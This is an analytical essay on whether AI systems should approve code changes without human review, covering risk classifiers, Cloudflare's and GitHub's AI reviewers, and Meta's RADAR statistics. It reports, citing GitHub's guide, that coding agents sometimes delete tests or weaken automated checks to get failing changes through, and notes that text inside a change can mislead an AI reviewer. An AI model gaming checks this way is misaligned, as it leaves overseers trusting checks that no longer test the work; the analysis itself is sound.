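Limits on size make more sense as a way to protect the quality of review. PostHog calls line count a rough proxy for quality, since people stop reading carefully beyond a certain length. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* explains that Customer.io, which makes messaging software, scores the extent of a change separately from its subject. If a change touches several risky subjects, only the riskiest one counts. Good tests can raise the system's confidence in a change but can't lower the change's complexity score.

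Bates gives the example of a developer who writes a background job to find inactive users. The job needs only an ID, an activity count and a date for each user. The code is tidy and the tests pass, but the data object it sends to an outside service also contains each user's full record, including name and email address, and the service stores everything it receives. Customer.io's system followed the data through the code and escalated the change to a person. A simpler filter that went by size or by words in the diff could have missed the problem, because the names and email addresses appear in a different file.

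Any limit also gives engineers a reason to stay under it. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that engineers at Assembled, a maker of customer-support software where AI came to approve 43% of merged changes, shaped their pull requests to suit the approval policy and split large changes into smaller ones so that each was more likely to qualify. Much of this was welcome. The pull requests had better descriptions and more evidence of testing, and the revert rate held steady at 0.8%. At Framer, an engineer has an agent move changes that only rearrange code into a separate pull request, which AI approves, so that the human reviewer sees only the part that matters. PostHog recommends splitting agents' work into stacked pull requests of under 400 lines each, and notes as a bonus that StampHog can then approve them.

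Pull requests that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Suppose one adds an unused function that fetches a user's complete record. A second adds an internal page that calls the function, and a third makes the page reachable from outside. Someone who read all three together would probably object, but a classifier that evaluates them a week apart might label the first two LOW, and perhaps the third.

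Feature flags can produce the same effect unintentionally. Vercel counts a feature behind a switched-off flag as low-risk, which is reasonable while the flag stays off. But AI can approve a dozen such changes separately before a one-line edit turns the flag on and releases them all to users at once. Unless the classifier treats that edit as no less risky than all the changes combined, no human assesses the feature as a whole. Reddit also uses feature flags, so its rules would need to cover this case.

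Splitting a change into smaller parts gets around the decision rule only if the company applies the same threshold to each part as it did to the whole. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a change has a 0.5% chance of a $20,000 fault that only a person would catch. The expected loss is $100, which is more than the $60 a review costs, so a person should review it. If the change is split into five equal parts, each has an expected loss of $20. If the company still compares that with $60, all five parts skip review, and the total expected loss is still $100. But reviewing a fifth of the change should cost about a fifth as much, or $12, which is less than the $20 expected loss, so a person should still review each part.

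A company could guard against this by having the classifier judge a stack of related pull requests together, or by adding up what AI has recently approved in the same part of the code. Assembled instead tracks how many automatic reviews each engineer requests and how many of their changes pass. It also talks to the heaviest users, partly to learn whether they have found ways to game the policy. Its team found that its first policy was far too strict. After a couple of rejections, engineers stopped submitting changes to the system, so the policy saved no time and the team stopped learning where it was wrong.

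## How does an AI reviewer check a change, and what does it miss?

A risk classifier decides only whether AI may approve a change. An AI reviewer must then look for faults in the change, and the safety of AI approval depends heavily on how many the reviewer finds. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and speeds up their delivery, has described its own AI reviewer in unusual detail. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) covers 48,095 pull requests that the system reviewed in 5,169 repositories between March 10 and April 9, 2026.

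### One review at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's engineers first gave a model a diff and asked it to find bugs. It returned vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. They then built a system that divides the work among several AI agents.

A review starts when an engineer opens a pull request, and runs alongside the other automated checks. A short program first measures the diff to decide how many agents to use. A change of up to 10 lines normally gets two agents, and one of up to 100 lines gets four. Larger changes, and changes to any file whose path suggests security, get at least seven. The smallest review costs 20 cents on average, compared with $1.68 for the largest. Correcting "Sumbit" to "Submit" would get the smallest review, but so would a two-line edit to a server's settings, unless the file's path suggested security.

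The program then removes files that would only distract the agents. These include lock files, which record the exact versions of outside software a product uses, and most machine-generated code. It keeps database migrations because they need review, even though tools often mark them as generated. The agents therefore don't read the whole change, and other checks have to cover an update that alters only a lock file.

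Each agent can open the parts of the diff that concern its subject. It also gets the pull request's description, colleagues' comments and any earlier findings, and it can search the rest of the codebase. Text inside a change can mislead an AI reviewer, so Cloudflare cleans some of that text before the models read it.

In a full review, up to seven specialist agents work in parallel, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's engineering standards and the instruction files that coding agents read. Each specialist labels its findings as critical (likely to cause an outage or open to attack), a warning or a suggestion. The security specialist's instructions limit it to problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and rule out theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found that telling the specialists what to ignore was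 the most useful part of the instructions, because engineers soon stop reading a tool's findings when too many are speculative.

A coordinator, which runs on a more capable model, then reads all the findings. If two specialists report the same fault, it keeps one report. It drops nitpicks, false alarms and speculation, and checks uncertain findings against the source code. The coordinator can correct a specialist's mistake this way, but it can also discard a correct warning.

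The findings that survive determine the verdict:

| Remaining findings | Result |
|---|---|
| None, or suggestions only | Approval |
| Some warnings, but no risk to the live service | Approval with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdrawal of any earlier AI approval |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to the live service | Block on merging |

Cloudflare deliberately favors approval, so its AI reviewer still approves an otherwise clean change with one warning. A human reviewer can force an approval by commenting "break glass", which happened on 0.6% of pull requests. In a later post, Cloudflare says the AI reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge if a change breaks a mandatory rule in a standard the company enforces.

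When the author adds a new commit, the system reviews the change again, starting from its previous findings. It closes discussions of faults the author has fixed and reports the remaining faults again. If a developer has answered "won't fix", it treats the finding as resolved. If the developer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator considers the reasons and may defend the finding. Pull requests went through an average of 2.7 reviews each, and the median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98.

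The "won't fix" rule makes sense if a colleague will also review the change. If the AI's approval were the only one, an author could dismiss a finding and then get the approval it had blocked. A company that used this design for AI approval would need to change the rule, at least for critical findings.

Cloudflare counted 159,103 findings in the month, or about 1.2 per review. That total measures how often the agents reported a fault, but not how often they were right or how many faults they missed. It may count some faults more than once, because the system repeats unfixed findings at each new review. Of the 7,425 critical findings in Cloudflare's breakdown, the code quality specialist made 6,460 and the security specialist made 484. So a deny-list of sensitive subjects might miss many of the changes with serious faults.

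### Faults that are hard to see in a diff

Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that its AI review system was not a replacement for human review, "at least not yet with today's models". It said the agents lack information about why engineers designed a system in a certain way. They can detect a change to an interface, but can't confirm that every program that depends on it has changed to match. They also have trouble detecting faults that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. A similar gap in knowledge contributed to Reddit's outage of March 2023.

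@IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) summarizes GitHub's May guide to reviewing pull requests from coding agents. It describes faults that can pass every test, such as a list that skips one item at a page boundary, or a missing permission check in code that no test reaches. Agents also sometimes delete tests or weaken the automated checks to get a failing change through. This is especially dangerous for AI approval, which relies on those checks to catch what the AI reviewer misses.

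The guide recommended using AI review as a filter before human review, not as a replacement for it. Four months later, GitHub added an option for administrators to let Copilot approve pull requests.

### GitHub's tests

To measure what AI reviewers miss, a company needs a set of changes whose faults it already knows. GitHub built one called ReviewBench, with 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes these as representative of pull requests on GitHub. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub collected possible faults from human reviewers, later corrections to the code, analysis tools and AI models. It then merged duplicates and assessed each fault against the same criteria. The main score is recall, the share of known faults that a reviewer finds. Precision is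 the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct.

Late in 2026, GitHub used ReviewBench to compare one model with two. With a budget of $3 per review, the best setup that used a single model caught 61.3% of critical bugs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. GitHub used these and other tests to design three tiers of review:

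| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8, across three models |
| Filter for findings | Voting | An additional AI reviewer | An additional AI reviewer |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

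Balanced had the highest precision, at 75%, so a quarter of its comments did not point to a real issue. The recall figures in the table cover issues of every severity, so Balanced's 61% is a separate result from the 61.3% for critical bugs. GitHub also tested the tiers on different pull requests. It ran Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million, including customers' changes, but Max only on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, its parent company.

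Copilot's Max tier seems better suited to AI approval than Lite. In August, GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) recommended Lite for straightforward changes, such as documentation updates and small fixes. Those are typical routine changes, but Lite catches the smallest share of issues. GitHub designed Max for a final check before merging, which is the role an AI reviewer fills when no human will review the change. Even Max costs much less than the $60 assumed earlier for a human review.

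Voting may be part of the reason Lite catches less. Copilot publishes a comment only if enough of Lite's four reviewers report the same issue. Suppose, with invented figures, that each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of spotting a certain fault and a 10% chance of raising a certain false alarm. If one report is enough, the four catch the fault 87% of the time and raise the false alarm 34% of the time. Requiring two reports reduces the chance of the false alarm to 5%, but also reduces the chance of catching the fault to 52%.

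@IT reports that the Claude Code team's reviewer has separate agents vote on each finding and posts only those with enough votes as comments. Voting reduces false alarms but can also discard true findings. That is acceptable in a tool that only comments, because a person may still catch the fault. When AI gives the only approval, a fault can reach users even though one of the agents spotted it. A company could keep the vote for comments but send a change to a person whenever any agent reports a critical fault. That would mean more human reviews, many of them for false alarms.

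### From a benchmark to routine changes

GitHub's percentages do not show how many routine changes would be released with a fault. By design, ReviewBench contains fewer tiny, single-file changes than GitHub as a whole, and those are the changes most likely to count as routine. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) is even less like everyday work. It consists of pull requests that introduced bugs developers later fixed, so every change in it contains a fault.

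A benchmark like this estimates what share of faults a reviewer catches. To know how many faults get through, a company also needs to know how many changes contain faults. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes have a critical fault. A reviewer that catches 61% of them finds about 12 and lets about 8 through. If only one change in 1,000 had such a fault, the same reviewer would let through about 0.4 per 1,000.

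The catch rate could also differ for routine changes. Faults in small changes may be easier to spot because there is less to read. But if the AI risk classifier has mislabeled a dangerous change as routine, an AI reviewer working from the same diff may miss the danger for the same reason.

Recall also depends on which faults the benchmark counts. ReviewBench can't include a fault that people, tools and models have all overlooked, so missing it doesn't lower a reviewer's measured recall. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) counts the issues that human reviewers raised on 350 pull requests. The eight models it tested found 15–31% of these when they saw only the diff. These scores are probably lower than GitHub's partly because the models were older and partly because people also comment on design and their team's habits, which a model can't easily infer from a diff.

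### When two reviewers make the same mistake

The value of adding a second reviewer depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If each reviewer catches 61% of the 20 critical faults in the earlier example, the first misses about 8. If their errors are independent, the second catches 61% of those, leaving about 3. If they miss exactly the same faults, all 8 or so remain.

| Review | Critical faults that get through, out of 20 |
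|---|---|
| One reviewer that catches 61% | 7.8 |
| Two such reviewers with independent errors | 3.0 |
| Two models that together catch 66.2%, as in GitHub's test | 6.8 |
| Two such reviewers with identical errors | 7.8 |

In GitHub's result, using two models closed only about 13% of the gap left by the best single-model setup. An equally good and fully independent reviewer would have closed 61%, so the result is much closer to what we would expect if both models made the same errors. But the two models shared the $3 budget, so each may have run on less money than the single model did. A second reviewer with its own full budget might close more of the gap.

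An AI reviewer misses some bugs by chance, and running the same model again can catch them. In an earlier GitHub test on live pull requests, combining several runs raised recall by 13.6%. More runs can't help when the reviewer lacks the necessary information, for example when a change breaks another company's program that no reviewer can see. Other misses come from a model's training, and a different model may catch those.

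GitHub built a tool called Rubber Duck to take advantage of such differences. When a Claude model writes code in GitHub's command-line tool, Rubber Duck has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 criticize the work. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that Rubber Duck caught a change to the forum software NodeBB that would have broken email confirmation. Three files still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote. With Rubber Duck, the smaller Claude Sonnet closed 74.7% of its performance gap with the larger Claude Opus on a set of coding tasks. The comparison was with Sonnet working alone, so some of the gain may have come from having any second opinion.

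Shared errors are a particular concern when the same model writes and reviews a change. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this with security flaws, using a program that can prove mathematically that a flaw is exploitable. When models reviewed code in which they had produced such flaws, they detected 70 of 89 (78.7%), so a model can often catch a flaw in review that it introduced while writing. But a reviewer running on the same model would have missed the other 19. Ordinary scanning tools might have missed them too, since six industry tools combined missed 97.8% of the proven flaws in the study.

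### Finding and repairing security flaws

*Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarizes a peer-reviewed study that tested how well models find and fix flaws written by people and by AI. The researchers took 2,315 pieces of code in the programming languages C, C++ and C# from conversations between developers and ChatGPT. Using scanning tools and manual inspection, they found 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. The split was fairly even, with 25 in code that users had supplied and 31 in code from the model. In September 2025, they gave the files to three models:

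| Model | Flaws found, out of 56 | Flaws repaired, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

Overall detection and repair rates were about 75–80%, up from roughly 50% in the researchers' October 2024 experiment. Current models are much newer and may do better. But every file in the test had a vulnerability, so the results don't show how often a model would raise a false alarm on sound code. The researchers could also count only flaws that they or their scanners had found. Many code samples were incomplete, so they don't resemble a pull request in a large product, where a flaw may depend on several files.

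AI-written fixes are a separate problem for AI approval, because an agent may fix a fault that the AI reviewer reported and then submit the fix to the same reviewer. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* cites a 2026 study by the password manager company 1Password of complex vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places. Only 26% of the AI-written fixes fully removed the vulnerability without materially changing how the program behaved. On average, 53.9% failed to remove the vulnerability, added a new one, or did both.

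A later review criticized 1Password's method because some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and the models did not run at their highest reasoning setting. The review found that 86% of the patches blocked the attack supplied with the test. This doesn't show that the repairs were complete, because a patch can block one attack and leave the code open to another. Fixing a routine change should usually be easier, but a reviewer still has to check the repair as carefully as the original code.

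### How good was the human approval?

An AI reviewer that misses four critical faults in ten sounds unfit to approve anything, but the person it replaces misses faults too. Voss, in *The Merge Is the Signature*, describes a study of five large software projects presented in 2024 at ICSME, a conference on software maintenance. Reviewers had approved 64.7% of the sampled pull requests without writing a comment. These reviews were about three and a half times as likely as those with comments to show signs of an approval given without proper examination. (Researchers call this the "LGTM smell", after "looks good to me", a common note of approval.)

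That sample predates most of today's coding agents, so it reflects human review before the recent surge in code. At the company He and colleagues studied, approvals without comment held steady at around half up to April 2026. Neither figure measures the share of changes that nobody read, because some reviewers read a change carefully and then approve it without comment.

In the ICSME study, pull request authors were also more likely to add commits after a reviewer approved without comment. When they did, the reviewer had not seen part of the final change. An AI reviewer can easily avoid this problem by checking the change again after each new commit, as Cloudflare's agents do and a busy colleague might not.

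The effect of removing the human reviewer depends on how well people reviewed changes before. Suppose, as an invented example, that a human reviewer reads half of all changes carefully, catches 60% of the critical faults in those, and approves the rest unread. The overall catch rate is then 30%. Of the 20 critical faults, the human reviewer would let 14 through, compared with about 8 for an AI reviewer that catches 61%. If every change went to both reviewers and their errors were independent, between 5 and 6 would get through.

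Replacing this person with AI would therefore prevent about 6 critical faults per 1,000 changes. But if the AI was already reviewing every change, removing the person would let 2 or 3 more through. That number would be higher if the person was good at catching what the AI missed, as an engineer who remembers a past outage might be.

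## What happened at companies that did this earlier?

The largest known record of AI approval comes from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the company's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), had reviewed 535,290 proposed changes and merged 331,720 of them. Anthropic, Intercom and Customer.io have published shorter accounts of their systems. All four companies report few reverts or incidents, or falling rates of them. But they let AI approve only changes that already looked safe, so it is hard to tell how much the AI reviewer contributed to these results.

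### How RADAR works

Meta built RADAR because its engineers could no longer keep up with code review. Over a year, the number of significant lines per merged human change roughly doubled, and the number of changes per developer each month rose 51%. AI agents accounted for over 80% of that rise. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, scripts that make the same kind of edit across a whole codebase, such as replacing an old interface with a new one. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers approve the script once and RADAR accepts its changes without reviewing each one. If a language model writes the edits, the results vary, so each change has to pass RADAR's checks separately.

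Other changes come from RACER, Meta's AI agent for well-defined chores such as removing unused code. RACER follows runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for one type of job. A runbook qualifies only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and produced enough merged changes for its record to be meaningful. Each runbook has a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. Meta also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that AI doesn't alter the test infrastructure without human review.

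A change that AI wrote then has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that needs an additional review.
2. The Diff Risk Score, a machine learning model, must rate the change below a threshold.
3. A language model must read the change and find only safe edits in it.

Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a code change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta first used it to choose which changes could still go in during code freezes, when it holds back most updates. A P20 threshold admits the 20% of changes with the lowest scores, and P50 admits the lower-scoring half. Runbooks with a strong safety record get P50, while other AI sources get P20. Each organization within Meta can choose its own threshold, and one has relaxed its threshold for AI-written changes so far that the language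 model does nearly all the filtering.

The score covers only some of the causes of serious incidents. Meta (2025) wrote that code changes cause more of its serious incidents than any other category, but that configuration changes are another large source. It was building separate models for configuration changes.

In the third check, the language model compares each change with lists of safe and risky signs. Formatting, documentation, added tests and the removal of unused code are safe. Bugs, security holes, performance risks and large structural changes are risky, and any one of these sends the change to a person. The model must also reach a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often changes that meet this threshold are faulty. Approved changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

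Changes written by people face a stricter threshold, P5 by default, and a two-step process. The author must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who respond when something breaks. If the change passes the first step, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards, so a fault may reach users before the review. The second step applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that review too. Authors can always choose to wait for a human review before merging.

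### What Meta measured

At its peak, RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes a day, and it recently approved 60% of eligible ones. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had a third of the revert rate of all other changes and one-fiftieth of the production incident rate. Some online summaries give the revert figure as 1/13, but the paper has 1/3 throughout. With samples this large, chance can't explain either difference.

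However, the paper gives only ratios. A third could mean 1% compared with 3%, or 0.1% compared with 0.3%, and a company considering Meta's approach would want to know the actual rates.

The denominator is also unusual. Meta divides the reverts by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including roughly 204,000 that RADAR did not merge. If the revert count covers only merged changes, the rate looks lower than it should. Dividing by merged changes alone would raise the revert ratio from 0.33 to about 0.54 and the incident ratio from 1/50 to about 1/31. The paper doesn't give enough detail to determine whether the revert count is limited to merged changes.

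Meta also relaxed its risk-score threshold from P25 to P50. This could have been the most informative part of the study, because the newly eligible changes were ranked as riskier than any allowed before. Adams and colleagues conclude that RADAR approved more changes without becoming less safe. But they report the approval rate only after the threshold was relaxed, so readers can't tell how much it rose.

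The safety ratios combine all 535,000 changes from before and after the move. As a made-up example, if engineers reverted 1% of the first 435,000 changes and 2% of the last 100,000, the revert rate would have doubled after the move, but the combined rate would be 1.2%, close to the original 1%. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that Meta may have changed its models and rules around the same time.

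Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, and they don't define the figure, but two readings make sense. If changes reviewed by people took 330% longer than RADAR's, they took 4.3 times as long, so a 10-hour wait would fall to about 2.3 hours, a reduction of 77%. If they took 3.3 times as long, the wait would fall to about 3 hours, a reduction of 70%.

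The median time changes spent waiting for review and in review was only 35% lower. Both results could be right if much of the time RADAR saves is outside review, for instance because it merges approved changes that their authors would have left waiting. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so 35% is the safer number to quote.

Adams and colleagues describe their method as a "difference in differences style" comparison, but they don't publish the full model. Their results compare RADAR's changes with changes that people reviewed. Simple changes tend to get through review quickly either way, so some of the time saved probably reflects the kind of change rather than RADAR.

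### RADAR in open source

In its May playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) announced a plan to rebuild RADAR as open-source software, and by November the project was using the result, GreenLight. The plan allowed AI approval only for changes written by maintainers who already had the right to approve other people's changes to the same files, so the system relies on people the project already trusts. That matters more in open source than inside a company, because almost anyone, including an attacker, can submit a pull request.

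PyTorch said it wanted to make it easier to merge pull requests that were already easy to review, without lowering its standard for merging. Under the same playbook, the main repository accepted AI-written code only if a person had read it. AI approval on those terms means that one person reads the code instead of two.

RADAR excludes changes to open-source code, so GreenLight applies the method to changes that Meta's own version leaves to people. As evidence that this would work, PyTorch said only that its team had used RADAR inside Meta and thought its approvals were good. No figures on GreenLight's reverts or incidents have surfaced. InfoQ notes that OpenAI and Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, describe similar ways to automate approval while having people review risky changes.

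### Anthropic's fall in reverts

According to @IT, the Claude Code team's lowest risk tier, which needs no human approval, covers changes to wording and documentation, features that only Anthropic's employees use, and additions that a feature flag controls. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, as do changes to some sensitive areas, such as the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines. The riskiest code needs approval from two people. A second classifier can call for a human reviewer even when the tier doesn't require one.

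Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50, doubling the volume and cutting the share reverted by 40% would give 2,000 pull requests and 60 reverts.

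The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall because pull requests get smaller. Suppose engineers split each of those 1,000 changes in two, and each bad change has its fault in only one half. They would still revert 50 pull requests, but out of 2,000, so the share would halve even though the code was no better. Osmani, Lunt and Wang don't report whether pull requests got smaller. Their figure also combines all three tiers, so readers can't tell from it how the changes without human approval turned out.

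The team's most instructive case is a failure of its AI reviewer. One pull request for an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night, as the AI reviewer raised problems, an agent fixed them, and the reviewer raised more. The team traced the lines that kept attracting comments and found that about 59% had been there since the first review, @IT reports. Much of the night's work therefore went on faults that the AI reviewer could have reported at the start instead of a few at a time.

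If an AI reviewer can find new faults in old lines on its tenth reading, a clean first reading is weaker evidence for approval than it seems. Reading everything 50 times isn't practical, particularly because agents respond to every trivial comment, which causes another round of review.

The team changed its rules for repeat reviews to make them finish sooner. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. These changes could mean either that the AI reviewer had become more thorough on its first reading or that it had started to let more problems through. To tell which, the team also tracks recall by running the AI reviewer every day on past pull requests that caused incidents or needed reverting. Engineers who know the code have already confirmed where each bug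 was.

Anthropic's system still lacks a circuit breaker, a control that would automatically tighten approval when reverts or incidents rise. The engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person approving them. For now, somebody has to notice an increase on a dashboard and act on it.

### Intercom and Customer.io

At Intercom, AI approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The company started with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. The wait at the 75th percentile, a measure of the slower approvals, was 6 to 16 times shorter. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, AI wrote, reviewed and approved 497 pull requests that reached production.

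Intercom also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the part that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, which users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. These figures compare changes by who wrote them, not who approved them. They are easy to misread, partly because Intercom then describes the AI-written code as reviewed and approved through its automated pipeline. The design company ZURB, for example, wrote in its newsletter that Intercom's "AI-approved PRs" had a lower revert rate than human ones.

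Intercom's low revert rate for AI-written code doesn't show that AI approval is safe. Agents drive over 93% of the company's pull requests, but AI approves only about 19%. Even if agents wrote every change that AI approved, people must have approved about four-fifths of the agents' work. If the revert rates come from a similar period, the low rate mostly reflects changes that humans approved. Comparing it with the rate for human-written code is also uneven, because the remaining 7% of pull requests probably includes unusual jobs that engineers didn't trust an agent to do.

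Customer.io reports no production incidents from more than 500 AI approvals over three months. AI approves over 60% of its pull requests, and those took a median of 33 minutes to merge, compared with 3.5 hours before the system existed. But only the earlier figure includes difficult changes. Pull requests that the system sent to a person as high-risk took about a day, which Bates considers correct because such changes need time. Excluding changes that slow would have made the rest look faster even without AI.

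| Company | Share approved by AI | Time | Reverts | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (RADAR) | 60% of eligible changes | Median review time 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes | One-third the rate of other changes | One-fiftieth the rate of other changes |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Not reported | Not reported | Share of all pull requests down by over 40% | Not reported |
| Intercom | Over 19% of all pull requests | Approval 6 to 16 times faster at the 75th percentile in the pilot | None in a pilot of just over 100 | Downtime from faulty code changes down 35% across the company |
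| Customer.io | Over 60% of all pull requests | Median merge time 33 minutes, against 3.5 hours before | Not reported | None in over 500 AI approvals |

Every company in the table reported its own results, as did Vercel and Ona. Anthropic also sells AI review tools, and the other companies use these reports to attract engineers or customers. This doesn't make the numbers false, but a company that abandoned AI approval after a bad month has much less reason to write about it, so the published cases probably overrepresent successes.

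### Would the changes have been safe anyway?

AI approves only changes that a risk classifier has already judged safe, so these changes should have low revert rates no matter who approves them, or even if nobody does.

Suppose a company merges 1,000 low-risk changes and 1,000 others, all approved by people. Engineers later revert 10 of the low-risk changes (1%) and 40 of the others (4%). The company then hands the low-risk changes to an AI reviewer that approves everything without reading it. If human review had not been preventing any reverts among the low-risk changes, engineers would again revert 10 of them and 40 of the others. The company could truthfully announce that its AI-approved changes have a quarter of the revert rate of human-approved ones, even though the AI reviewer has no skill.

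The AI reviewer could even be making things worse. If human reviewers had been catching faults in the low-risk changes, removing human review might double the reverts among those changes from 10 to 20, and AI-approved changes would still look twice as safe as the rest.

Selection could easily produce Meta's revert ratio of a third. The incident ratio of one-fiftieth is more striking, but the Diff Risk Score is designed to separate changes by their risk of causing an incident. Adams and colleagues give the example of a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 of 10,000 changes will cause an incident, the score flags 1,000 changes, including 60 of the bad ones, a rate of 6%. The other 9,000 include 40 bad ones, a rate of 0.44%. The unflagged changes are therefore 13.5 times less likely to cause an incident, even before review.

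RADAR then excludes more changes by dropping runbooks that have caused a recent incident and accepting only edits that the language model rates as safe. A fiftyfold difference could come mostly from choosing the right changes. Choosing them well is an achievement and the purpose of the system, but it doesn't show that AI reviews a given change as well as a person would. Adams and colleagues say that their comparison is not a causal estimate.

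Company-wide figures avoid this problem because they include every change, however it was approved. In the example, if AI approval doubled the reverts among low-risk changes, the company's total would rise from 50 to 60. In this respect, Anthropic's falling share of reverts and Intercom's 35% drop in downtime are more reassuring than Meta's ratios. But a lot else changed at the same time. Intercom spent those months trying to double the productivity of its whole research and development organization. Its AI reviewer also refuses large pull requests, which pushes engineers towards smaller changes that are easier to undo.

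### The companies' reply

Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused an outage. This shows that human review let serious faults through, but it is weak evidence that AI approval is safer, because people approved all the changes, faulty or not. Intercom adds that most of its largest outages came from infrastructure, unexpected patterns of use and other companies' failures, not from product code.

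Its AI reviewer has also caught problems a person would probably have missed. In a test on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line change to some text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

A low incident rate among AI-approved changes shows that the company lost little by skipping human review on them, because a human reviewer can't prevent more incidents than actually happen. If AI approves 500 changes and none causes an incident, human review would have prevented none, even if the changes were easy. This argument depends on the absolute number of incidents, not on the ratio between AI and human incident rates, which isn't a fair comparison when AI approves the easier changes.

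The remaining problem is that the samples are small. For Customer.io's 500 approvals, a 95% confidence interval for the incident rate extends up to about 0.7%. If a review costs $60, as assumed earlier, that justifies skipping review where an incident would cost less than about $8,000, but not for changes that could take down the service. Intercom's pilot is even weaker evidence. If engineers normally revert 0.5% of such changes, a sample of 100 would contain no reverts about 61% of the time.

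Meta has the numbers to provide much better evidence but hasn't published its absolute rates. It does offer one piece of direct evidence about the value of a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that experts examined every production incident from RADAR's changes and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. People tend to find faults obvious in hindsight, which makes that judgment more persuasive.

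However, the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents. If there were only five, the result would be consistent with human reviewers catching as many as half of such faults in the long run. The experts also looked only at incidents, not at changes that engineers reverted before any visible harm occurred.

### Assigning changes at random

A randomized trial would answer the question much more directly. The company would take only changes that its classifier marks as eligible and its AI reviewer would approve, then randomly assign half to merge on the AI's approval alone and half to need a person's approval too. Because of the random assignment, the two groups should contain the same mix of easy and difficult changes, and any lasting difference in reverts, incidents or later bug fixes would come from the human review.

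Human reviewers shouldn't see that the AI reviewer found no problems with a change, or they might approve it for that reason. If an engineer asks for a colleague's opinion on a change in the AI group, the company should still count that change in the AI group. Otherwise the worrying changes would end up in the human group, which is the flaw in Vercel's comparison.

The trial would need about 7,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reverts from 1% to 1.5%. Detecting a rise in incidents from 0.1% to 0.15% would take about 78,000 in each group. RADAR approves around 15,000 changes a day at its peak rate, so Meta could collect enough for the revert test in just over a day and for the incident test in under two weeks. Customer.io has 500 approvals every three months, so it would need nearly eight years for the revert test.

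At half an hour each, the 78,000 reviews in the human group would take 39,000 hours, or about 20 engineers' work for a year. The smaller test on reverts would take about a tenth of that. Meta would have to supply the reviewers, and it built RADAR because it was short of them.

Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) used randomized safety trials at Meta to study AI-written patches in code review, so the method would not be new to the company. Three of those researchers also co-wrote the RADAR paper.

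## Who answers for a change that no second person approved?

Human reviewers catch mistakes, and a randomized trial could show how many. Companies also require a second person's approval so that no employee can alter the live product alone. An engineer who wanted to read a stranger's private messages would have to deceive a colleague or recruit one. Auditors call this separation of duties, and many engineers call it the four-eyes rule. Counting reverts wouldn't measure the rule's value, because sabotage by employees is rare and the rule works partly by deterring it.

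GitHub's *3 ways to meet compliance needs without slowing down agility* (2023) treats code review and separation of duties as distinct parts of a compliance program. One approval often serves both purposes, so a company that replaces the approver has to check that the new arrangement still serves each.

AI can at least partly serve the first purpose, catching mistakes. PostHog's *How we review PRs* explains that the company asks for a second engineer because reviewers nearly always find something, such as a bug, a slow query or a confusing design. AI reviewers find many of the same problems but miss some.

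### One employee and an AI approver

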